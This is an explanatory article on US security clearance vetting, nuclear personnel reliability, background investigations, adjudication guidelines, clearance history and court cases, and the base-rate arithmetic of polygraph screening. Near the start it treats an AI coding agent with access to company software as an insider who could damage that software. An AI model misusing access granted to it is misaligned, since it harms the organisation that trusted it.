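# Security clearance vetting and nuclear personnel reliability programs as protection against trusted insiders

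## What clearance vetting is for and how it is organised

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, federal agencies vet applicants by collecting records and testimony about them and weighing the results against published guidelines. The agencies keep checking people for as long as they hold a clearance. People who work with nuclear weapons are also covered by the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), in which supervisors certify and observe them.

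These arrangements exist because secrets and weapons are useless unless somebody can handle them, and whoever does so could also misuse them. Guards and passwords keep strangers out but do little against a person who already has a badge and a password, and no investigator can observe what that person intends. An insider is someone with authorised access who may use it to do harm, deliberately or not. An archivist who can copy war plans and the technician who maintains the server that stores them are both insiders. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and nearly all insiders are loyal. It also applies to an AI system to which an organisation has given such access. For example, a coding agent with permission to change a company's software can damage that software much as an employee could.

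### Levels, eligibility and need to know

Clearance decisions are part of a wider process that agencies call personnel vetting. According to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, this process must determine whether a person is suitable for government work, whether they may have access to government buildings and computer systems, and whether they may see classified information or hold a sensitive position.

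Classified information has three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could do. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, gives the definitions from a 2009 executive order. Disclosure of Confidential information could reasonably be expected to damage national security; for Secret information the expected damage is "serious", and for Top Secret "exceptionally grave". The strength of a military unit might be Confidential, a plan for using the unit Secret, and the workings of the cipher that carries its orders Top Secret. Sensitive Compartmented Information is a designation that gives people who already hold a Top Secret clearance access to particular compartments of intelligence, though it is often mistaken for a fourth level. The vetting standards also cover L and Q access, familiar from the Energy Department's nuclear work, and place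 L alongside Secret and Q alongside Top Secret.

Walsh and colleagues explain that a person gets access to classified information only when an agency has judged the person eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a need to know the particular information for official duties. An analyst of Asian trade with a Top Secret clearance, for example, has no claim to read submarine patrol routes. Because need to know depends on the job, an agency can withdraw access when the job changes without thinking any worse of the employee.

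### Errors in both directions

Any check on people can fail in two ways. A false negative is a disloyal person who passes, such as an applicant who already works for a foreign intelligence service. A false positive is a loyal person who fails, such as an engineer who loses a clearance because debts from a parent's illness look like a motive for selling secrets. For a given method of checking, a stricter standard reduces false negatives and increases false positives.

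How much each error matters depends on the base rate, the share of disloyal people among those being checked. If 50 of five million cleared workers were spies, the base rate would be one in 100,000. Nobody knows the real rate, because only known spies can be counted. But at rates near one in 100,000, even a fairly accurate check will flag far more loyal people than disloyal ones.

The two error rates are hard to measure in practice. An agency learns of a false negative only if it later catches the person. It almost never learns of a false positive, because an applicant it turned away has no chance to prove loyal in the job. Officials can measure speed and coverage, and official reporting relies heavily on both. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) lists delays, computer problems and a lack of measures for the quality of investigations as reasons GAO put the clearance process on its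 list of high-risk government programs in January 2018. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) still uses the share of the workforce under automated checks as its main indicator of how well agencies manage risk. The council, a committee of senior officials that runs vetting reform, rated progress on that goal "poor". Full coverage would be worth having, but a coverage figure gives no estimate of how many disloyal people the checks would find.

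### Admitting, watching and limiting

An organisation that cannot see intentions can still protect itself in three ways, and each depends on a different assumption.

An organisation can decide carefully whom to admit. Its main tools for this are the background investigation, which gathers records, interviews and references about a person, and adjudication, the decision under published guidelines on whether those findings permit a clearance. Some agencies add a polygraph test. This process assumes that a person's past is a guide to future conduct and that investigators can get a true picture of that past. It offers little protection against someone who was honest when cleared but changed his mind ten years later.

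It can also watch the people it has admitted. In continuous vetting, government computers keep checking official and commercial records on cleared people. Employers record what staff do on office machines, and colleagues and supervisors report behaviour that worries them. Such monitoring can catch a change in someone's intentions if the change leaves evidence and someone reads it before the damage is done.

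An organisation can also limit what any one person is able to do. Need to know is one such limit, and another is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or one of its critical components. These limits don't depend on judging whether someone is trustworthy, so they still work when the other checks have cleared someone they shouldn't have. But they make work less efficient, because analysts who cannot see one another's material miss connections, and a task for one technician takes two. The two-person rule can also fail if the two technicians collude.

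Real programs mix these methods. The PRP, for instance, screens people before they start, has supervisors observe them afterwards, and operates alongside the two-person rule.

### Disloyalty, unreliability and carelessness

Insiders do harm for different reasons, and a check that works for one kind of insider may be nearly useless for another. A disloyal insider means to serve another cause or master, like an officer who hands documents to a foreign government. An unreliable insider may wish no harm but has habits or troubles that make his conduct hard to predict, such as a weapons technician who drinks or a clerk whose debts leave him open to a bribe. A careless insider is loyal and steady but might take a classified drawing home to finish work at the weekend.

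Clearance vetting aims at all three, but the evidence it gathers bears mostly on unreliability. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of information in continuous vetting: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and whatever the agency adds. The terrorism and travel categories have some bearing on allegiance. Credit files and arrest records show whether a person is in trouble, which is thought to make people easier to recruit or more likely to break rules. That is plausible, but a spy who acts from conviction, pays his bills and has no criminal record would produce very little in most of these categories.

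The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) puts more emphasis on unreliability, because a technician's fitness for duty on a given day matters a great deal when the work involves a nuclear weapon. Limits and monitoring at work are the best protection against carelessness. For example, a computer that blocks copying to portable drives stops both careless employees and thieves from copying files that way.

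### From the loyalty program to Trusted Workforce 2.0

Modern American vetting began by looking almost entirely for disloyalty. In March 1947 President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9835, which created a loyalty program for the civilian federal workforce. Agencies had to check new and serving employees, and loyalty boards could recommend dismissal if they saw reasonable grounds to believe a person was disloyal. Membership of an organisation that the Attorney General had listed as subversive counted as evidence. The test concerned politics and associations, and it applied to employees whether or not their jobs involved secrets.

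President Dwight Eisenhower replaced that program in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450. It required each agency head to ensure that a person's employment was clearly consistent with national security, and it widened the grounds for doubt to include dishonesty, heavy drinking, drug addiction, some mental illness and anything that might expose a person to coercion. The list also included "sexual perversion", which agencies used to dismiss gay employees. The order tied the depth of an investigation to the harm a person could do in the job, and today's tiers of investigation still follow that principle.

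Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in August 1995, set common standards across agencies for access to classified information. It came about a year and a half after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow, and it required people with access to let investigators see certain financial and travel records. It also barred agencies from refusing a clearance on the basis of sexual orientation alone, and gave rejected applicants a written explanation and a way to appeal. Under its central rule, a person's history must affirmatively support eligibility, and officials must resolve doubts in favour of national security. The government therefore accepts that it will refuse some loyal people in order to admit fewer disloyal ones.

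By the 2010s, complaints about vetting were mostly about delay. Investigations took months, backlogs persisted and agencies followed different practices. In March 2018 the leaders of the Performance Accountability Council launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of the whole vetting process. Its largest change is continuous vetting, which replaces the periodic reinvestigation of clearance holders every five to ten years.

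### Who does what

More than 100 departments and agencies take part in the clearance process, which the employing agency starts. Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves; an agency or cleared contractor must first have a job that requires one and sponsor the applicant. The agency reviews the applicant's questionnaire and may issue an interim clearance while the investigation continues.

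The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, then does the background investigation in about 95 per cent of cases. The CIA, the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency are among the agencies that may investigate their own people. GAO notes that most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, whereas DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) says DCSA makes 85 per cent of the government's national security clearance decisions. Both can be true because Defense staff and contractors make up about 93 per cent of the population in question. By its own figures, DCSA completed more than 2.6 million background investigations and about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal year 2025, and kept about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting.

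A 2008 executive order made the Director of National Intelligence the Security Executive Agent, with authority over the rules for investigations, adjudications and polygraphs for classified access and sensitive positions. The director's staff also inspect about 30 agencies or parts of agencies a year. The director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets the rules on suitability for federal employment and on credentials for entering buildings and systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and OPM write the common principles together, as in their *Federal Personnel Vetting Core Doctrine* (2021). Both directors sit on the Performance Accountability Council with a senior Defense official, and a deputy director of the White House budget office chairs it.

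OPM once ran most of the investigations as well. In 2015 two intrusions into its computers compromised sensitive information, including vetting files on more than 22 million federal employees and contractor staff, according to *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO. A vetting file can describe a person's debts, drinking and foreign relatives, so a foreign intelligence service could use a collection of these files to decide whom to approach. The President gave the Defense Department responsibility for the computer systems in 2016, and the department took over the investigations in 2019.

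### How many people hold clearances

The latest official count found for the whole government, from GAO, is about 5.4 million people eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive position on 1 October 2022. About 5 million of them worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. Older counts used a narrower definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports a fall from 5.1 million clearances in 2013 to 4,249,053 in fiscal year 2015, with 1.36 million people holding Top Secret clearances at the start of the following year. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) reports that in October 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information and 2.9 million had active clearances. Some of the apparent growth since then may therefore come from the wider definition.

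More recent figures cover only the Defense Department and leave out four of its intelligence agencies. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, estimates that roughly 5.5 million people were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal year 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had access. The rest had kept their eligibility after leaving cleared jobs or while holding posts that did not require access. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the total includes people who have left the department but remain in its records, and it has grown because of hiring by the armed forces and federal law enforcement.

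All these totals are approximate. GAO checked 305 official clearance statistics from seven agencies against the underlying case records for one quarter of 2024 and found that 191 of them, or 63 per cent, were inaccurate or incomplete. The statistics covered basic matters such as how many people in an agency held a clearance and how long a decision took. Of the 118 that were inaccurate, 60 were off by 50 per cent or more.

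## Background investigations and the decision to grant a clearance

Dana Reyes, a hypothetical software engineer, works for a defence contractor that wants her on a project requiring a Top Secret clearance. She is 34, calls a cousin in Manila every month and tried marijuana at a party in 2021. In 2022 she lost her job and ran up $24,000 on two credit cards, and the banks sent both accounts to debt collectors. She has since made 25 monthly payments of $600 and still owes $9,000. Investigators can find out some of this themselves, but for the rest they depend on her or on people who know her.

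### The questionnaire

Reyes starts with Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages that applicants complete online. She must list her homes, jobs and schooling for the past ten years, name relatives and people who know her well, and disclose foreign contacts and travel, arrests, drug use, certain mental health matters and unpaid debts. Many of the questions go back only seven years. She must also state whether she has ever taken part in terrorism or tried to overthrow the government, though a saboteur would answer no. Lying on the form is a federal crime. Reyes also signs releases that let investigators collect her records.

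The government is replacing the SF-86 with the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ), which the White House budget office approved in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). The PVQ merges the SF-86 with the forms for public trust and non-sensitive jobs, and takes a new approach to marijuana, mental health and foreign connections. Adoption has been slow. DCSA began using the PVQ in April 2026 for the updates that people file every five years after they have been vetted, and the Performance Accountability Council counted little more than 300 completed forms that quarter. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), cleared contractors may use either form for these updates. A new applicant like Reyes would probably still get the SF-86.

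Reyes will get the most thorough kind of investigation. Standards from 2012 set out five tiers, with Secret clearances in Tier 3 and Top Secret in Tier 5. In 2022 ODNI and OPM issued new standards with three tiers. According to GAO, the Moderate Tier covers Confidential and Secret access, the High Tier covers Top Secret, and the Low Tier is for low-risk jobs without classified access. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency with approval to investigate under the new standards, and other agencies have until the end of fiscal year 2027 to follow.

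### Records, interviews and references

Before anyone interviews Reyes, her sponsoring agency reviews the form and checks her credit, identity, citizenship and entries in federal financial and law enforcement databases. If nothing alarming turns up, the agency may let her start work on an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time. These preliminary decisions took about 24 days on average for high-tier positions in spring 2026.

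Record checks work best where an institution had its own reason to keep a record. Reyes's banks reported her delinquent accounts to credit bureaus long before she applied, so investigators will see them whether or not she lists them. Fingerprints would link her to an arrest under another name, and her university can confirm her degree. But nobody recorded the marijuana, and record checks would probably also miss a cash loan from an uncle or a conversation with a foreign official in a café.

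An investigator then interviews Reyes about her answers. According to Walsh and colleagues, the interview is meant to confirm that the questionnaire is accurate and complete, and to explore any discrepancies or omissions. The investigator can ask how she got into debt and compare her answer with employment and bank records. He can also ask how close she is to her cousin and whether the cousin has ever been curious about her work. He will usually have only her account of the cousin, because he is unlikely to interview someone in Manila. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

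Investigators also interview people who know Reyes. She chose the references on her form, and they may leave out anything that would hurt her, so investigators look for supervisors, colleagues and neighbours she did not choose. These people can describe things that no database contains, such as drunkenness, sudden spending or a grudge against an employer. Their remarks help only if somebody acts on them. Aldrich Ames, for example, kept his clearance after a 1983 investigation turned up comments about his drinking. Interviews also cannot reveal an intention that Reyes has never mentioned to anyone.

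The investigator passes the findings to an adjudicator, who decides whether to grant the clearance. For less complex cases, a computer service called eVetting can replace the adjudicator's manual review. By mid-2026, 39 agencies had adopted it.

### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators in every agency apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). Each of the 13 guidelines describes a concern, conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern.

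| Guideline | Example of a concern | Example of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for sabotage or espionage | Did not know the group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom a government could apply pressure | Contact is casual and infrequent |
| C. Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport | Dual citizenship comes only from parents or birthplace |
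| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes a person to coercion | It can no longer serve as a means of coercion |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire | Prompt correction before anyone raises the matter |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | A good-faith effort to repay, or a legal source for the money |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving | An established pattern of abstinence or reduced drinking |
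| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use | Past use, with evidence that it has stopped |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that may impair judgement | Treatment controls it and the person keeps to the treatment |
| J. Criminal conduct | An offence, even without a conviction | Time has passed and there is evidence of rehabilitation |
| K. Handling protected information | Keeping classified files on a home computer | Poor training caused the breach |
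| L. Outside activities | Paid work for a foreign government | The person gives up the work |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system | An unintentional breach, promptly reported |

Guideline A covers allegiance, which is closest to what the government most wants to know, but the Security Executive Agent concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance". An adjudicator can look for signs of disloyalty, such as sympathy with people who are planning sabotage. An adjudicator who finds none can only assume that Reyes is loyal. The other 12 guidelines deal mainly with unreliability and openness to pressure.

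The adjudicator then has to judge Reyes as a whole person, weighing favourable information along with the unfavourable. SEAD 4 lists nine factors to consider, among them how serious and recent the conduct was, how old she was, why she did it, whether she has changed, whether someone could use it to pressure her and whether it is likely to happen again. One serious problem or a pattern of small ones may be enough for a refusal. If the concern is not serious enough for a refusal, the adjudicator can approve her with a warning. If the concern is serious but the agency can manage the risk, approval can come with an exception that the agency records.

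In some cases, Congress does not let adjudicators use this judgement. The Bond Amendment, for example, bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. In other cases, adjudicators have considerable freedom, but they must resolve any doubt against the applicant. Two careful adjudicators could disagree about the same file. Walsh and colleagues add that one agency may accept a risk that another finds unacceptable, because their missions differ.

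### The same debt, disclosed and concealed

Suppose Reyes lists both credit card accounts. Her failure to pay is a concern under Guideline F because people in financial trouble may be tempted to raise money illegally. In her favour, she fell behind after losing her job, and her creditors can confirm 25 payments. A foreign intelligence officer could not blackmail her by threatening to reveal a debt the government already knows about. An adjudicator could reasonably clear her, perhaps with a warning about future debts.

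Suppose instead that Reyes leaves both accounts off the form. Her debt, its cause and her payments are the same, but the credit report exposes the omission, which raises a concern under Guideline E. Deliberate concealment can disqualify her whatever the size of the debt, and refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers normally leads to an unfavourable decision. Anyone who knows about the concealment could also use it to pressure her. She could repair much of the damage by correcting the form before an investigator confronts her with the credit report. The adjudicator would also have to consider whether she had forgotten an account, since an honest mistake is not deliberate concealment.

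It makes sense to treat a lie about a debt as worse than the debt, because investigators rely on applicants for much of their information. The Security Executive Agent also reasons that someone who falsifies a form may be unwilling to protect secrets. However, investigators are best at catching lies they can compare with a record.

Applicants' candour also depends on whether they think it is safe. SEAD 4 forbids adjudicators to hold mental health counselling by itself against anyone, but many service members believe it will count against them. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, calls this belief a "pervasive myth". A soldier who believes it may hide his treatment or go without it, and he is more likely to lose his clearance for hiding treatment than for getting it.

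### Refusal and appeal

If the adjudicator decides against her, Reyes can challenge the decision within the executive branch. Executive Order 12968 entitles her to a written explanation as detailed as national security permits, and it allows her to hire a lawyer, reply, and request a review. She can also ask for the documents behind the decision, although the agency can withhold some. An agency head can deny these procedures in a particular case by certifying that following them would damage national security.

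As a contractor's employee, Reyes can usually get a hearing as well. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that the Defense Department had no authority to take away an aeronautical engineer's clearance on the word of informants he could not question. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractor employees hearing rights. Today the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals sends people like Reyes a statement of reasons. She can answer it in writing or appear before an administrative judge, who hears witnesses and can look at her repayment records. The losing side can go to an appeal board, and in every case the burden of persuasion is on her.

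The share of applicants who are denied a clearance is hard to establish. The Performance Accountability Council's latest quarterly report has figures for speed, backlog and coverage, but none for denials or revocations. In the mid-2010s ODNI gave Congress denial rates for individual intelligence agencies, which ranged from under one per cent to several per cent. These rates leave out applicants who withdrew and people who never applied because they expected a refusal. A low rate might therefore mean that sponsors choose well, that unsuitable people don't apply or that adjudicators miss grounds for denial.

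### When the investigator cuts corners

Adjudicators can consider only the information investigators give them. The government privatised part of the investigative work in 1996, and U.S. Investigations Services (USIS) supplied many of the investigations for much of the period since. OPM paid USIS between $95 and $2,500 per investigation, depending on the type, and the contracts required a USIS reviewer to check every investigator's report before the company sent the case to OPM.

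The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) alleged that between March 2008 and September 2012 USIS released at least 665,000 investigations as complete, about 40 per cent of its total for the period, although at least one report in each had not been through quality review. Blake Percival, a former USIS manager, had brought the original lawsuit.

According to the complaint, senior managers set revenue goals and worked out how many cases staff had to release to meet them. Employees called the practice "dumping" or "flushing", and one told his superiors in April 2010 that he had "flushed everything like a dead goldfish". Staff used a program called Blue Zone to mark large batches of reports "Review Complete", starting with the simplest cases.

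OPM came close to discovering this in April 2011. Its analysts found in one week of data that a few employees had released implausibly large numbers of cases, and that USIS reviewers had never opened many of the reports they were supposed to have approved. USIS blamed software problems. The Justice Department alleged that the company stopped dumping while auditors were on site and kept deficient cases out of its logs. USIS also held a separate contract to help OPM with final reviews, and its staff allegedly used what they learned there to avoid dumping the kinds of cases federal reviewers were likely to examine.

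USIS had removed a check that could have caught poor work in these 665,000 cases, and nobody knows how many mistakes got through as a result. The cases did not necessarily all contain errors or invented fieldwork, and OPM staff later reviewed some of the files. USIS also carried out the 2011 reinvestigation of Edward Snowden, the contractor who later leaked National Security Agency files. In a settlement that the Justice Department announced in 2015, USIS and its parent company gave up payments they valued at $30 million or more, and the government released them from liability under the False Claims Act.

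### How long the process takes

Besides the widespread errors in clearance statistics described in the previous section, GAO found that 36 of the 42 official figures it checked on processing times were wrong. Most of the errors came from one mistake at DCSA. Agencies were supposed to drop the slowest 10 per cent of cases, measured from start to finish, and then use the remaining cases to calculate the average time for each phase. DCSA also dropped the slowest cases in each phase. It could therefore have left a case that took 60 days to initiate out of the average for initiation, even if the case went quickly afterwards and should have been counted.

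This made every phase look faster than it was. The General Services Administration's average time to initiate a case was reported as 28 days when it should have been 36, and the Defense Department was reported as meeting a goal on contractor cases that it had missed. DCSA used the faulty method from fiscal year 2020 and corrected it for data from the start of fiscal year 2025, so much of the data that Congress and the public saw in between understated how long the process took. GAO did not choose its seven agencies at random, but DCSA's mistake affected the measurement of 95 per cent of completed clearances across the government.

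The improvement in more recent figures is real, because correcting the mistake would have made the phases look slower. In Czyz's testimony for GAO, the fastest 90 per cent of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The Performance Accountability Council's figures for high-tier cases rose to about 220 days later that year and fell to about 148 by early 2026. The council's target is now 75 days.

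The background investigation itself averaged 82 days for high-tier cases in spring 2026, when the council began counting every case. On the older measure, which excludes the slowest tenth, the average was 67 days, down from 157 in the summer of 2025. But the number of unfinished investigations at DCSA rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the same quarter, and the council expects this to slow investigations again. Reyes can therefore expect to wait roughly five months, or longer if her debts need extra inquiries.

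### Loyal people kept out

Vetting also excludes loyal people. The clearest example is the removal of gay men and lesbians from government work, which began in the late 1940s and intensified under Eisenhower's 1953 order. Historians estimate that thousands lost their jobs. One was Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case. In 2009 the director of the Office of Personnel Management apologised to him.

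Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees. A Senate subcommittee that endorsed this argument in 1950 relied heavily on the case of Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. Yet the policy of excluding gay people created much of an American employee's vulnerability, because exposure would end his career. The Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban on gay employees in 1975, but gay applicants still faced obstacles to getting clearances until the 1990s.

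In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, citing his past ties to communists and his opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. He had also lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach from a friend who had mentioned a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. An adjudicator today would take that lie seriously under Guideline E.

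The 1954 proceedings were still unfair. The three board members studied FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI listened to his conversations with those lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract ran out. The government lost his advice for the 13 years until his death in 1967, and other scientists saw how unpopular policy advice could become part of a security case. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, saying that the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own rules.

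### Egan and presidential discretion

Courts rarely correct mistaken clearance decisions. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine base in Washington State, and the Navy refused him a clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he had failed to disclose. He then lost his job because it required the clearance. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board that hears civil service appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal.

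Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority in *Egan* that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future behaviour, and that outsiders are poorly placed to second-guess it. He traced the president's authority over secrets to his constitutional role as commander in chief, and wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance. The ruling left Congress free to provide for more review. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court allowed a gay man dismissed by the CIA to bring constitutional claims. It is still disputed how far *Egan* bars such claims when they concern a clearance.

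Since 2025 President Donald Trump has tested these limits by naming people whose clearances he wants revoked. On his first day back in office he ordered agencies to revoke any clearances held by John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and by former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter saying that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. In March 2025 he withdrew access to classified information from Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and others, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Other orders suspended clearances at law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials at Trump's direction.

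The administration argues that the president controls access to secrets and that former officials have no entitlement to it. It says the signers of the 2020 letter used the prestige of their intelligence careers to influence an election. Trump has also pointed out that Biden stopped him from receiving intelligence briefings in 2021. On this view, Trump is openly using a power that the Supreme Court recognised in *Egan* and that agencies exercise in his name every day.

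Critics reply that the power to judge security risks should not be used to punish speech or legal work. SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to judge each case on its merits, which is hard to reconcile with revoking the clearances of dozens of people named on a list. Critics also warn that analysts may soften unwelcome findings if a later president could end their careers over those findings. The administration's argument is stronger for retired officials who no longer need access than for serving officers or for lawyers whose clients depend on their having access.

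Several judges have accepted part of the critics' case. In 2025 federal district judges in Washington struck down the orders against four law firms, and the government appealed. That December another judge barred the government from enforcing the March order against Zaid. He distinguished summarily revoking a clearance to retaliate for legal work from an agency's individual judgement of risk. His ruling left agencies free to revoke Zaid's clearance for other reasons through normal procedures.

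The president can also use his discretion to give people access. In January 2025 Trump authorised interim Top Secret access of up to six months for new officials whose investigations were unfinished. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an article by a former intelligence official, cites a news report that one close aide worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process and repeatedly declined to start it. The former official accepts that a new administration cannot leave important posts empty for months, but objects to granting access and then not finding out what the risk is.

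## Polygraph tests and the arithmetic of searching for rare spies

If Dana Reyes's project belonged to the CIA or the National Security Agency, she would probably have to take a polygraph test too. Agencies hope the test will uncover what record checks miss. Eleven federal agencies were screening employees this way when a committee of scientists reviewed the evidence for the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Congress had sharply limited private employers' use of polygraphs in 1988, largely because of doubts about their accuracy, but exempted the government.

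### From a reaction to a conclusion

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises with sweating. Examiners use these measurements to try to detect lies indirectly, on the theory that lying causes fear or arousal, which then affects the measurements. But an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may react in the same way, so examiners compare each person's reactions to different questions.

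The Defense Department developed one polygraph format, the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, for screening. The examiner asks Reyes a relevant question, such as whether she has given classified information to an unauthorised person, and a comparison question, such as whether she told even one lie in the first 20 years of her life. He instructs her to answer no to the comparison question. In theory, she will react more strongly to the lie she was told to tell if she is loyal, but the relevant question will worry her more if she is a spy.

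The examiner repeats the questions several times and scores each physiological measure on a seven-point scale, conventionally from −3 to +3. Negative scores mean a stronger reaction to the relevant question. If Reyes's scores on the question about classified information add up to −5 and the agency's threshold is −3, the examiner will record a "significant response". If the threshold were −6, the examiner would not record one.

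The charts are only part of the examination. According to the National Research Council, the interview beforehand can last from 30 minutes to two hours or more. The examiner may ask Reyes to pick a playing card and deny having picked it, and then identify the card to convince her that the machine works. Some examiners rig this demonstration. If she has a significant response to a question, the examiner tells her that she seems to have a problem with it and asks why. She might remember mentioning the project's name to her cousin, in which case the examiner can reword the question and test her again. She might also confess to something serious, or have no idea why she reacted.

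The final judgement can therefore depend on the examiner's manner and expectations as well as on the charts. The committee also found that no agency had clear and stable agreement on how to judge answers to screening questions. Reyes could think she was lying when her answer was true, because she wasn't sure whether a project's name was classified.

### A known event and an open-ended search

Polygraphs are better suited to investigating a known event than to screening. If a burglar entered a house through the bathroom window and the police have kept this secret, an examiner can read a suspect a list of possible entrances. A suspect who claims to know nothing about the burglary but reacts most strongly to the correct answer on this list and on several similar ones probably knows more than he admits. Screening can't use this method because there is no known act of espionage to ask about.

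Screening applicants also requires assuming that their answers about the past help predict future spying. The agency wants to know whether Reyes will betray secrets she hasn't yet seen, but the examiner can ask only about her past. If she lies about having used marijuana, the agency has to decide, with little help from research, whether that makes her more likely to spy.

The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of polygraph tests about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Volunteers who lie about a staged theft have much less to lose than a spy. The committee concluded that polygraphs can detect lies about specific incidents "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided the people tested have not been trained to beat them. It expected screening to be less accurate, but found only one field study of pre-employment screening, and that study was flawed.

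### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee then asked what would happen if an agency used a fairly accurate test, with an accuracy index of 0.90, to look for 10 spies among 10,000 employees. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller, not the percentage of people the test judges correctly. A useless test would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data, so 0.90 was generous.

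An agency with such a test still has to decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. The committee calculated results for a strict cutoff and a lenient one, and the last two rows of the table follow from its figures.

| Result | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
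| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | 1 in 21 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the strict setting, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and the test results would not show whom to investigate first. The lenient setting produces far fewer accusations but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but an agency that skipped the test and cleared everybody would be right about 99.9 per cent of them.

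The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed. In this case, the probability that a person who failed is a spy equals the share of employees who are spies and fail, divided by the share of all employees who fail. If S stands for being a spy, L for being loyal and F for failing the test, the rule is:

P(S | F) = [P(F | S) × P(S)] ÷ [P(F | S) × P(S) + P(F | L) × P(L)]

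The vertical bar means "given". The base rate, P(S), is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001, so P(L) is 0.999. With the strict setting, P(F | S) is 0.8, because eight of the ten spies fail, and P(F | L) is about 0.16, because 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees fail. The numerator is 0.0008 and the denominator is about 0.1606, so the result is about 0.005, or half of one per cent.

A spy is therefore five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee, yet nearly everyone who fails is loyal, because loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to one. A failed result from the same test is far more likely to be correct when many of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council also imagined 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Among those who failed, 83 per cent would be guilty with the strict setting and 98 per cent with the lenient one. A detective could reasonably come to trust the polygraph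 after years of such results and then be badly misled by it when screening employees.

An agency also learns very little when an employee passes the lenient test. The chance that any given employee is a spy is one in 1,000 before the test and one in 1,245 after a pass. Yet the committee met officials in several agencies who believed that a pass cleared a person of suspicion. Such officials might relax other precautions, which could leave the agency less safe than it was without the test.

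### Other tests for rare traits

Bayes' rule also applies to other tests for spies. P(F | S) could be the chance that a spy has unexplained money in the bank, or that monitoring software flags a spy's downloads. A person who fails is more likely than not to be a spy only if P(F | S) × P(S) is greater than P(F | L) × P(L). If the base rate is one in 1,000 and the test catches 80 per cent of spies, meeting that condition requires it to wrongly flag no more than about one loyal person in 1,250, whereas the strict polygraph setting flags about one in six.

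The problem gets worse when spies are rarer. In the earlier example of 50 spies among five million cleared workers, a test with the strict setting's error rates would catch 40 spies and fail about 800,000 loyal people.

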